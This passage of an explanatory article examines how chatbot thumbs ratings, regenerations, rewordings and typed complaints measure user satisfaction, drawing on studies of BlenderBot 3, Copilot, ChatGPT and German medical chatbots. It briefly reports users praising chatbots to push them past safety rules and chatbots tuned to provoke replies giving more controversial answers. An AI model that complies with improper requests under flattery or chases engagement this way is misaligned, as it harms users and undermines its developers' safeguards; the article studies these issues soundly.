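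That estimate is probably too high. Park and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of dissatisfied and other customers, although only a fifth of raters were dissatisfied, which makes a network predict dissatisfaction too often. Their accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one in five of the customers who were not dissatisfied. If the silent customers had been exactly as satisfied as the raters, the network would have flagged about a third of the silent customers. It flagged 54.5%, so overprediction can explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

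The network learned only from customers who rated their chats, so it may not work on those who didn't. The researchers had three people read 100 unrated chats and judge whether each customer was dissatisfied. Their majority verdicts agreed only modestly with the network's (Cohen's kappa was 0.30). The finding is good evidence that some customers who don't rate are dissatisfied, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

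Satisfied users may be more likely to leave ratings in one system and dissatisfied users in another, so it isn't safe to correct a chatbot's positivity rate with a rule of thumb such as "only angry people leave feedback".

### Weighting the ratings

The standard correction is to give more weight to ratings from groups that seldom rate. The company first estimates the response propensity e for each answer, using information that it has about rated and unrated answers alike, such as the topic, the device and the user's country. It then counts each thumbs-up as 1/e satisfied readers, adds these up, and divides by the total number of answers, N:

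estimated q = (1/N) × sum of 1/e over all answers with a thumbs-up

A chatbot might give 9,000 answers about spreadsheets, of which users rate 1%, and 1,000 about relationships, of which they rate 9%, so each topic gets 90 ratings. If 54 of the spreadsheet ratings and 81 of the relationship ratings are positive, the raw positivity rate is 75%. When each topic is weighted by its number of answers, the 54 count for 5,400 satisfied users and the 81 for 900, which makes 6,300 out of 10,000, or 63%. The raw rate is too high because relationship answers were rated more positively and received half the ratings, though they were only a tenth of all answers.

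For weighting to work, every kind of answer must have some chance of being rated, and satisfied and dissatisfied readers must be equally likely to rate answers that match on topic and the company's other records. Statisticians call such ratings "missing at random." If people unhappy with spreadsheet advice are three times as likely to click as people happy with it, weighting does not remove that bias. Weighting can also make an estimate unstable when ratings are rare. At the 0.6% rate that Nam and colleagues found, each click would represent about 170 replies.

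Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation illustrates how much bias can remain after weighting ratings by topic. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as a satisfied user. They sorted the answers by topic, dropped the roughly half that fit no topic, and simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The true share of satisfied users was 62%, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive, and weighting by topic raised that figure to only 38%.

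Their own method adds the assumptions that roughly 7% of satisfied users click a rating button and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, while allowing both figures to vary by topic. This gave an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In all 50 repetitions with new simulated clicks, the interval contained the true share.

But the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from a range that averaged 7%, so one of the assumptions was right from the start. When Morandi and Viswanathan instead made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate, their method was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the raw positivity rate. A company therefore can't tell whether the correction would help unless it knows how likely each group is to rate.

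For a real product, they suggest estimating r−/r+ by dividing the number of thumbs-down by the number of thumbs-up. This assumes that half of all users are satisfied, so putting the ratio into the odds formula always gives an estimate that 50% of users are satisfied, whatever the ratings are. The method's answer can move away from 50% because it allows for uncertainty about the ratio and uses differences between topics, but much of the answer still comes from the initial guess. They also mention a safer option, which is to have people judge a small set of answers and compare the result with the estimate, though the judges' idea of quality may differ from users' satisfaction.

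The problem is worse when the only possible reaction is positive, as with Meta's hearts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study a similar case, in which a company knows only whether a user copied an answer. They note that people often copy factual answers they like but rarely copy a chatbot's small talk, even when they enjoy it. Treating every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore train a reward model to score small talk as bad.

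Wang and colleagues' method estimates two probabilities for each answer: that the user likes it, and that she is in a position to act on her opinion. It uses these to divide the uncopied answers among three groups: those the user liked, those disliked by someone who would have copied a good answer, and those disliked by someone who wouldn't have copied anything. They prove that training on these proportions is unbiased if the proportions are correct. But the data contain only the product of the two probabilities. A 10% copying rate could mean that users like a tenth of the answers and copy all of those, or that they like every answer and copy a tenth. Distinguishing between these cases requires information beyond the copying record. Wang and colleagues tested the method on existing explicit ratings after hiding labels, so they knew the true labels, which a company with real logs would not.

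### Asking people

A company could avoid much of this bias by choosing answers at random and asking the users who received them for a rating. If everyone replied, 1,000 ratings would be enough to estimate the share of satisfied users to within about three percentage points, and the company wouldn't need to model which users choose to rate. It could also add a middle option to the rating scale.

Samsung asked all of its customers for a rating, and about a sixth replied. If we assume nothing about the rest, the true share who would have given at least three stars could be anywhere from 13% (if all the customers who didn't reply were dissatisfied) to 97% (if none were). With a 90% response rate and 80% positive replies, the range would shrink to between 72% and 82%. The response rate therefore matters more than the number of replies.

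Asking for ratings can help even when many people ignore the request. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) found that requests made online customer reviews less extreme and more representative. With a request, people don't have to remember to review or find the form, so some with milder opinions may respond. In a chatbot, though, a request in the middle of a task may irritate people, and some may rate the answer lower because of it.

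Paying people also lowers the threshold, because even someone with no strong feelings has a reason to rate if the payment is worth more than the effort of clicking. But it also gives people a reason to click without reading. If 80% of users are satisfied but a fifth of the paid ratings are random clicks, the share of positive ratings falls to 74%. Companies can look for careless raters, for example by checking whether they clicked before they could have read the answer, but honest people sometimes judge quickly too. The payment must also be the same for praise and criticism, so that raters have no incentive to favor praise.

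According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer works, he and his co-authors also propose giving more weight to product reviews from people who review often, since they are less selective. This makes sense on a site where many customers review much of what they buy. But chatbot users who rate nearly everything may be unusual in other ways, so giving their ratings more weight would reduce one selection bias at the risk of increasing another.

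### Comparing versions of one product

Many companies only need to know whether a new version is better than the old one, which is easier to determine than the true share of satisfied users. If the ratio r−/r+ is the same for both versions, it cancels out when we divide one version's odds by the other's. The version with the higher positivity rate then also has the larger share of satisfied users.

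The size of the improvement can still be misleading. Suppose the positivity rate rises from 75% to 80% and dissatisfied users are three times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating throughout. The true share of satisfied users rises from 90% to about 92%, which is less than half the increase in the positivity rate.

The assumption of a constant ratio can fail if the company moves the buttons, attracts different users, or changes the chatbot's manner. The company can control the first two by keeping the buttons the same and running both versions at the same time with randomly assigned users. It can't hold the chatbot's manner constant if that is part of what it wants to test.

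Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down separately gives a partial check. If r+ and r− stay the same and more users become satisfied, thumbs-up per answer must rise and thumbs-down per answer must fall. If both rise, at least one group has become more likely to click. In the invented example, both rise from model A to model B, thumbs-up from 90 to 170 and thumbs-down from 40 to 60. A company that looked at both counts would know that the versions differed in how readily people rated them, and that B's higher positivity rate was not a good reason to choose it.

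## How well a thumbs-up or thumbs-down tracks the quality of an answer

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings could still be unreliable, because users may misjudge an answer or click for reasons unrelated to its quality. To check, researchers compare the ratings with judgments from paid readers, experts or another AI model. These comparisons suggest that ratings track quality to some extent, but that a thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer is true.

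### Likes and dislikes of BlenderBot 3

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* has the most detailed comparison, although its chatbot is long out of date. For about 16,000 messages that BlenderBot 3 sent in 2022, three crowdworkers each judged whether the message was good or bad, and the majority decided. Users who clicked thumbs-down could pick a reason from a short menu, so the researchers could examine each kind of dislike separately.

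In the table, the odds are the share of good messages divided by the share of bad ones. The last column compares these odds with the odds for unrated messages.

| User's reaction | Judged good by crowdworkers | Odds of being good | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% | 8.7 | multiplied by 1.8 |
| No rating | 82.5% | 4.7 | |
| Disliked: other reason | 70.5% | 2.4 | divided by 2.0 |
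| Disliked: nonsensical | 53.2% | 1.1 | divided by 4.1 |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 45.8% | 0.8 | divided by 5.6 |
| Disliked: off topic | 38.4% | 0.6 | divided by 7.6 |

A like raised the chance that a message was good by only seven percentage points, while a dislike marked "off topic" lowered it by 44. Crowdworkers still called almost half of all disliked messages good, when we weight each reason for a dislike by how often users chose it.

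Dislikes were more informative than likes because users were choosier about them. The table's figures imply that, across all of the bot's messages, users liked about 2.0% of the good messages and 1.1% of the bad ones, and disliked 1.2% of the good messages and 5.8% of the bad ones. Bad messages were therefore nearly five times as likely as good ones to be disliked, while good messages were only about twice as likely as bad ones to be liked.

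Dislikes were probably better evidence of quality than likes because many of BlenderBot 3's faults were easy to see. If someone asks about dinner and the bot replies about football, the reply looks wrong to the user and to a stranger who reads the conversation later. People like messages for more varied reasons, such as a joke or a shared opinion, and a stranger may not see the appeal. Likes were even weaker evidence in conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial, where they multiplied the odds by 1.3, compared with 2.0 elsewhere. Today's chatbots rarely talk nonsense, so none of these factors should be applied to them.

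### Errors by the people and models who check

The crowdworkers were also an imperfect standard, because they were reading other people's conversations and didn't know what each user had wanted. The researchers attributed the frequent disagreement over disliked messages to the general difficulty of assessing conversation.

Random errors by the crowdworkers would make ratings look less informative than they are. Suppose the majority verdict was wrong for 5% of messages, regardless of their quality or rating. The true factors would be about 2.6 for a like and 10.5 for "off topic". If the verdict was wrong for 10%, the factor for a like would be about 27, because almost every liked message would really have been good. Likes would then have been more informative than dislikes. The study is therefore good evidence that liked messages tend to be better and disliked ones worse, but weaker evidence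 of how informative each rating is.

The researchers also trained a small model to predict whether a message was good. Trained on about 94,000 of the users' thumbs, it matched 80.7% of the crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts. Trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements, it matched 88.8%. The test favours the crowdworker-trained version because crowdworkers also supplied the verdicts it was tested against, but it shows that users' thumbs alone contained a good deal of information about what other people would call a good message.

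Many companies now use AI models to judge answers, but these models can miss faults that a user would point out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert errors into 500 good answers in four ways. The same model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user complaint and once without. In 205 of the 2,000 cases, only the revision that used the complaint fixed the error. When an AI judge compared the two revisions in these cases, it preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time.

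The judge did even worse with real complaints taken from conversations. In 34% of these cases, it preferred the revision that had dealt with the complaint. That figure is less reliable, because a human annotator often disagreed with the automatic check about whether a revision had done so. These were also written complaints, which contain much more information than a thumbs-down. Still, when a user and an outside judge disagree about an answer, it isn't safe to assume that the user is wrong.

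### Copilot's thumbs and completed tasks

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, compared thumbs with an AI judge on a much larger scale to learn which kinds of work Microsoft's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, was good at. They randomly sampled about 100,000 American conversations from January to September 2024, and another 100,000 in which the user had clicked a thumb at least once. A language model matched each conversation to activities from a list of 332, such as editing documents or researching healthcare.

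Researchers studying Copilot calculated the share of rated conversations with positive feedback for each activity. They worried about selection bias, since people who use Copilot for some tasks might be harsher critics than others or rate more often. So they also asked a second model, GPT-4o-mini, whether Copilot had completed the user's task in each of a set of randomly chosen conversations. They counted partly completed tasks as failures.

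The two measures agreed well, with a correlation above 0.75 across activities. Visual design and data analysis scored low on both. *How People Use ChatGPT*, as quoted by Belshaw in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, reports a similar pattern for ChatGPT, where messages that ask for information or advice score higher both with users and with a model that estimates satisfaction.

The common Copilot activities with the most positive thumbs feedback included four about evaluating or buying goods and services and six about researching subjects such as health, law and culture. In the researchers' main ranking, communicating, teaching and writing ranked highest. But that ranking multiplies the completion rate by a measure of how much of an activity Copilot could help with, so the difference may have little to do with whether users and the model agreed about completed tasks.

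The high correlation is between averages over many conversations, so a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down may still be an unreliable measure of the conversation it rates. If Copilot usually fails to draw the requested picture, both measures will be low for visual design, even if they often differ on particular pictures. Tomlinson and a colleague later had people check the completion model on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Two people who read the same conversation agreed on whether the chatbot had completed the task only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa was 0.25), and the model's labels matched their judgments about as poorly.

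The two measures may also miss the same errors. GPT-4o-mini judged task completion from the conversation alone, so it could mistake a confident false statement about employment law for a completed task, as the user could. The especially positive feedback from Copilot's users on health and law research is therefore not good evidence that its answers on those subjects were accurate.

### Comparisons with expert checks

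The best recent comparison with medical experts is *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026), a study in Germany that gave patients access to ten chatbots. Each chatbot drew on the German clinical guideline for one rheumatic disease. The chatbots gave 6,291 answers between September 2025 and January 2026. Users rated 42.5% of these, an unusually high share, and liked 92.9% of the ones they rated.

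An AI judge assessed all the answers, using examples that two rheumatologists had scored. It rated 79.1% fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% incorrect, meaning that they contained a major error that could cause harm. Its correctness ratings agreed well with both doctors' ratings across 100 answers, but the researchers had used the doctors' scores to refine the judge's instructions, so this may overstate the agreement.

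Wilhelmi and colleagues didn't report how often users liked incorrect answers. If the answers that users rated were as accurate as the rest, about 560 of them would have contained some error. Users disliked only 190 answers in total, so even if every dislike went to a flawed answer, they would have liked about two-thirds of the flawed answers they rated. The real proportion could be lower if users mostly rated accurate answers, or higher if some dislikes went to accurate ones.

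Most of the dislikes don't seem to have been about errors. In 125 of the 190 cases, the reason was an insufficient answer. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a tool that summarises scientific papers. Of 2,433 thumbs ratings, 85% were positive, and the most common request among 383 neutral or negative comments was for more detail, ahead of complaints about wrong or missing references.

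People also seem to give answers a thumbs-up more readily than they trust them. Of the 602 people who filled in a questionnaire about the German chatbots, 67.3% found the answers trustworthy, which is 26 points below the share of ratings that were likes. The gap is only suggestive, because the people who answered the questionnaire may not be the same people who clicked the likes.

Ratings can respond to accuracy, however. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) studied a support assistant for business software that could look up short factual corrections based on earlier users' feedback. In a live test, the researchers hid the corrections from the assistant for one group and looked only at questions where it would probably have used one. Relative to the trend in a control group, users became 11.44% less likely to give a thumbs-up. The p-value was 0.055, so if the corrections made no difference,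 chance would produce a gap this large about once in 18 tries. The corrections may also have made answers more specific, which users might like for its own sake. But because this was an experiment on real ratings, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the German averages.

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, shows how hard it is to compare satisfaction and accuracy over time. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy, as assessed by experts and automated tools, has risen from 76% to 90%. In the latest pilot, 64% of users surveyed were satisfied. UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK* puts the figure for an earlier pilot, with about 1,000 users, at just under 65%. These figures don't show whether users noticed the improvement, because the two pilots had different users and the latest survey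 had only 45 responses, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

### What users can check

A user can judge some qualities of an answer by reading it, such as whether the tone annoyed her, whether it included the table she asked for, and whether it was too long. She can judge other qualities only by testing the answer. In one example from *Iterate Until Retrieved*, the assistant said that anyone with access to the admin panel could reset a teammate's password, when only the workspace owner could. A user who tried this would soon discover the error, which may be why the corrections seem to have affected ratings in that product.

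Code can run without errors and still be wrong. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, one corrupted answer contained a database command for deleting inactive accounts, but left out the condition that restricted it to those accounts. The command would run without an error message and delete every user. Someone who clicks thumbs-up when it finishes, before checking the database, is rating the lack of an error message.

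Factual errors are hardest to spot when they are plausible and the user has no quick way to test them. One of the German chatbots said that none of the drugs called JAK inhibitors was specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. It relied on a guideline that was older than the approvals. A patient already taking one of these drugs could catch the mistake, and one user did leave a comment naming two that are approved. A newly diagnosed patient would have no reason to doubt the answer, especially since it cited an official guideline.

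Users may also overestimate their ability to spot errors. In tests described in Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), some people believed they would notice any inaccuracy. Others thought the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, or that only a badly worded question could cause an error. Users who blame their own question for a bad answer are unlikely to click thumbs-down.

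People who can't tell how accurate each chatbot is may still be able to tell which is best. In *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, patients gave three sets of answers the same median score for accuracy, 5, while specialists gave one set a 5 and the other two a 4. But across their full range, patients' scores were higher for the set that specialists preferred. The better answers may also have been clearer or more detailed, in which case patients could have picked them out without noticing any errors. Patients could no longer identify the more accurate answers this way if a company made a chatbot's answers clearer and more detailed without making them more accurate.

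### What the click is about

Even users who can judge an answer well may instead rate whether they got the help they wanted. The German chatbots said that they couldn't answer 263 questions, and a rheumatologist found that the guidelines contained an answer to only 45 of them. The other 218 refusals were correct for a chatbot limited to those guidelines, but a patient who still has no answer could reasonably click dislike. If the company takes that dislike to mean the chatbot shouldn't have refused, it may train the chatbot to guess.

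Users may also rate an answer by whether they like the news in it, as the café owner did when she gave a thumbs-down to the warning about her rent. Some complaints are about a preference that the user hadn't mentioned. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent, and the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. When they had a model sort users' written complaints, it classified only 47.9% as containing a lesson that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with most of its classifications.

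People sometimes rate the product rather than the answer. In tests of GOV.UK Chat, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. Someone who waits a long time for an accurate answer may click thumbs-down because of the wait, and rewriting the answer wouldn't improve the rating.

Finally, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one message may be about the whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues included all the turns before the rated message when they analyzed thumbs ratings of Claude, which makes sense if the user's opinion had built up over time. Tomlinson and colleagues also counted feedback by conversation. A typical Copilot conversation matched about three user activities, so if a user asked for a report and a chart and disliked only the chart, the thumbs-down would count against the writing too.

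Asking users why they disliked a message helps interpret a thumbs-down. In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers judged as good 38% of the messages that users had disliked as "off topic", but 71% of those disliked for some "other" reason. A menu of reasons can only separate the complaints it lists, though. The German chatbots' menu included factual inaccuracy, repetition and lack of detail, but had no option for an answer that was slow, or correct but unwelcome.

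## What regenerations, rewordings and departures reveal

Users who don't rate a chatbot's answer still do something after reading it. They may regenerate it, reword their question, correct a mistake, say thank you, copy a paragraph, ask about something else or close the window. Companies log these acts as implicit signals, partly because one follows every answer, while ratings are rare. Google's developers, for example, rated only 0.6% of their programming assistant's replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) give two more reasons in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. The people in the logs are the closest available match to a chatbot's future users, and the company doesn't have to pay annotators.

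When users regenerate an answer, reword a question or leave, the company has to guess their opinion, because they do these things for their own purposes. Someone who rewords a question is trying to get a recipe or fix a spreadsheet, whereas someone who clicks thumbs-down is usually expressing an opinion.

### Regenerating an answer

Users may regenerate an answer because it was bad, but also because they are curious whether the chatbot will give the same answer twice, want ten more names for a café, or lost their connection halfway through.

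Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are unsatisfactory, and users regenerate 10% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, they regenerate 20 of the 200 unsatisfactory ones and 16 of the 800 others. Only 20 of the 36 regenerations, or 56%, follow an unsatisfactory answer, even though users are five times as likely to regenerate a bad answer as a good one. A user leaving an answer alone is even weaker evidence of its quality, because 180 of the 964 answers left alone are unsatisfactory, which is 19%, compared with 20% of all answers.

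Regenerations become weaker evidence of a bad answer as the chatbot improves. Suppose only 10% of answers are unsatisfactory, and users still regenerate 10% of bad answers and 2% of good ones. Per 1,000 answers, they regenerate 10 bad ones and 18 good ones, so 36% of regenerations follow a bad answer. The overall regeneration rate falls only from 3.6% to 2.8%, although the number of bad answers has halved. If the new version is also more fun to play with, and users regenerate 3% of its good answers, the rate rises to 3.7%. A company that treated every regeneration as a complaint would conclude that the better version was slightly worse.

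In 2023, Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, used regenerations as one of the labels in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Pang and colleagues describe the retry rate in that work as an approximation of engagement. Engagement may be what an entertainment app wants, but it isn't the same as quality. There doesn't seem to be a published study in which users of a general-purpose chatbot explain why they regenerated particular answers, so the 10% and 2% in the example are guesses.

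A company can use its own records to rule out some explanations for a regeneration, though curiosity is harder to detect. It can discard regenerations that follow a network error, and it can treat requests for names, poems and pictures separately, since people often want several of those.

### Rewording and correcting

A user who rewords a question presumably didn't get what she wanted, but many follow-up questions aren't rewordings. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, studied Naver Cue:, a Korean conversational search engine. They gave 72 people set tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a birthday party, and sorted 250 of the resulting exchanges by the motive and form of the follow-up question. GPT-4 then applied the same categories to 2,061 exchanges from the live service. Users' most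 common motive was to explore the subject further, followed by narrowing it down, while clarifying what they had meant came fourth.

Eight trained evaluators scored the search engine's answers in these exchanges. Answers that led users to clarify their question scored lower than others, and the evaluators found them especially uninformative. Scores were also low when the user replaced or removed a condition, but not notably low when the user added one. Someone who asks for restaurants and then adds that she needs a private room is building on the answer, while someone who starts again with "a family dinner, not a bar" is probably correcting a misunderstanding.

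These results are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 identified only about three-quarters of the motives correctly, and the evaluators weren't the people who had asked the questions. Kim and colleagues also dropped 239 exchanges in which the evaluators either couldn't tell what the user wanted or thought the engine had failed completely. Users would have had the most reason to reword their questions in those exchanges, so the study may understate the link between rewording and bad answers.

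A correction is usually clearer than a rewording because the user names the fault, though she may be mistaken or have changed her mind about what she wants. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UPSHIFT* that a single follow-up may reflect progress in the task, a change of subject or a correction that applies only to that answer. They look instead for changes that the same person requests repeatedly across conversations. A user who asks for shorter answers every week probably likes them short, whereas a single request may mean she was in a hurry.

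The method compares a model's internal activity during its first answer with its activity during the revised one. It averages the difference over a user's conversations, then adds that average to the model's activity when it answers the user's next question. An AI judge preferred the best adjusted answers to the ordinary ones by a margin equivalent to winning about 80% of head-to-head comparisons. The test is weak evidence about real people because the 40 "users" were language models playing people with given LinkedIn profiles, and the judge worked from the same profiles.

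### Complaints and thanks in ordinary messages

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined in more detail what people type after an answer. Its researchers, at New York University, read 109 full conversations and labelled each user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting a mistake, or asking for something the answer had left out.

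Thirty-four of the conversations came from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. Thirty of these users gave feedback in their second message, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. The other conversations came from LMSYS, a collection of chats with people who were comparing chatbots. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback in both collections was negative.

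These figures are much higher than the 3.89% of ChatGPT conversations in which the earlier analysis found feedback. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The New York University researchers count a request for more information as negative feedback. They treat one message that praises the answer and asks the chatbot to continue from step 17 as partly negative, though a user who wrote that could be happy with the first 16 steps. The LMSYS conversations also came from a data set that included only conversations already identified as containing feedback, and a user who leaves after one message can't give any.

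Two of the researchers agreed well on whether a message was praise, a complaint or neither, with a kappa of 0.74. Reading conversations is slow, so they used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in larger samples. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. All their results from larger samples therefore depend on a rather unreliable detector.

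An automatic scoring tool rated requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for complying with improper requests. Some LMSYS users trying to get around a chatbot's safety rules used praise to encourage it to go further. A company that rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that complied with improper requests.

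In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise scored highest for quality, perhaps because users were pleased when the chatbot did a difficult and clearly described task well. Praise may be better evidence of quality there because more of the users were trying to get something done, although even thanks that look sincere may only be polite.

Refusals don't seem to explain many of the complaints. Chatbots refused fewer than 3% of requests in every group the researchers examined, and they refused about as often before complaints as before praise.

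### Copying, continuing and leaving

People who copy an answer usually have a use for it, but that use may be checking it with a colleague or posting it online as an example of nonsense. Programmers often copy code to find out whether it works, before they have an opinion of it. Not copying is even harder to interpret, since people rarely copy small talk.

Leaving is equally ambiguous. If the café owner closes the window after the warning about her rent, the company can't tell from its log whether she was too annoyed to go on or had learned all she needed.

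Pang and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is designed to keep people talking. One of their labels counts an answer as good if the user replied to it and bad if not. A user who gets a perfect answer and leaves therefore produces one bad label, while a user who gives up after twelve failed attempts produces eleven good labels and one bad one. The researchers call such signals coarse proxies, and wanted to know which faults using them would encourage.

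The researchers used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot sent between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, they trained a model to predict whether an answer would produce it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate answers to each message, and the model picked the one it scored highest. Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with ordinary BlenderBot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for properties such as unfriendliness.

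In the table, the net preference is the share of comparisons that the new version won minus the share that it lost.

| What the chatbot tried to get | Net preference | Answers seeking information | Controversial answers | Unfriendly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
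| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Trying to get any reply at all didn't improve the answers, but it made more of them controversial, perhaps because people find it hard to ignore a provocation. Trying to get a long reply did best with the crowdworkers, although a long reply can also be an angry one. Trying to get a joyful reply halved the share of controversial answers. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each is based on about 200 answers, so differences of three or four points could easily be chance.

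The new versions also sought information more often, and asking a question is an obvious way to get a reply. But some of the increase came from choosing among candidates. When the chatbot picked the most probable of its 20 candidates, without predicting any reaction, the share of answers that sought information still rose to 43%.

Fewer controversial answers may not always be an improvement. Pang and colleagues note that avoiding them could prevent serious conversations about injustice or a bad day. A user who writes about a death in the family is unlikely to send a joyful reply, even to a very good answer.

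### Training on complaints

If users type so many complaints, a company could use them to train its chatbot to give better answers. The New York University researchers tried this with sets of 20,000 conversations in which their detector had flagged a complaint about an older chatbot's answer. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote a new answer from either the original request alone or the request together with the old answer and the complaint.

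The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers and used GPT-4 to score both models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions that people wrote for the test. WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them.

| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
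|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Simply choosing conversations with complaints didn't help on WildBench either. Models trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well in every case.

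The researchers suggest that answers written after seeing the user's complaint include things the user didn't originally ask for. For example, a user might ask for a chart and then ask for a label on its y-axis. A model trained to answer the first request with the labelled chart learns to add labels without being asked. This helps when requests are vague, but WildBench's requests are detailed, and a model that has learned to add what it guesses people want may follow them less closely.

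Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that complaints are useful and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement they produce. They tested two models on deliberately corrupted answers. The larger model repaired 86.3% without help and 95.6% when given a simulated complaint that explained the fix. The smaller model repaired fewer than half without help and about four-fifths with the complaint. With complaints from real conversations, the larger model's repair rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

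Yet when an AI judge compared the larger model's two revisions of each corrupted answer, it preferred the one written without the complaint 38% of the time and the one written with it 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. The model made more changes to facts and logic when it had the complaint, and more to tone and formatting when it didn't. The judge seemed to favour the changes to tone and formatting.

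Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried telling the models only that their answer was wrong, which is about as much as a model could learn from a regeneration. This raised the larger model's repair rate by 3.4 percentage points and the smaller one's by 10.3, roughly a third of the benefit of a full explanation. But every answer in that test was wrong. In the invented example, 44% of regenerations follow a satisfactory answer, and a model that treated those answers as wrong might make them worse.

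The two studies are largely compatible because they tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise an answer that somebody had complained about, but did not train them. The New York University researchers tested whether trained models answered new questions better. Judges that overlook repairs could explain one of their results on LMSYS. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint to the one written without it only 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it could see the complaint. Overlooked repairs are a less convincing explanation for the lower scores on WildBench, where the questions came without complaints and there was nothing to repair.

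The evidence from real complaints has another weakness, besides the human annotator's frequent disagreement with the automatic check. The check tested whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint, whether or not the complaint was reasonable. Complaints probably help a model fix the answer they are about, but it's still unclear how much they can teach it about other people's questions.

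### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

Chatterji and colleagues estimated user satisfaction in a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations without asking users. They used an automatic system to label each interaction good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message, as Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains. By mid-2025, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was highest for self-expression, at seven to one, and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

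ChatGPT may be better at responding to feelings than at fixing computers, but people also reply to it differently in the two cases. Someone whose program crashes will probably paste in the error message, while someone who has confided in the chatbot may reply warmly out of courtesy. Technical failures are also easier to notice than bad advice about a relationship.

A ratio of four to one in favour of good interactions is surprising, given that the New York University researchers found praise rare and complaints common. ChatGPT in 2025 was much better than the chatbots in their collections, which would explain some of the difference. The labels probably matter a lot too. One study counts a request for more detail as negative feedback, but a classifier built to detect satisfaction could treat the same request as a sign of interest.

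People find satisfaction hard to infer too. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human judgements of 149 WildChat conversations, and the annotators barely agreed with one another about the quality of the interaction (kappa was 0.13). If two annotators would agree half the time by luck, a kappa of 0.13 means they agree about 57% of the time. The New York University annotators reached 0.74, but they were labelling what a message did, which is easier than judging how its writer felt.

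Random errors tend to cancel out in averages over many messages, so a rising ratio of good to bad interactions is some evidence that users are more satisfied. But if the classifier consistently mistakes politeness for satisfaction, averaging won't stop it from overrating ChatGPT on every topic that people discuss politely. The classifier also has no next message to classify when a user leaves after a single answer.

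### Mouse and eye movements

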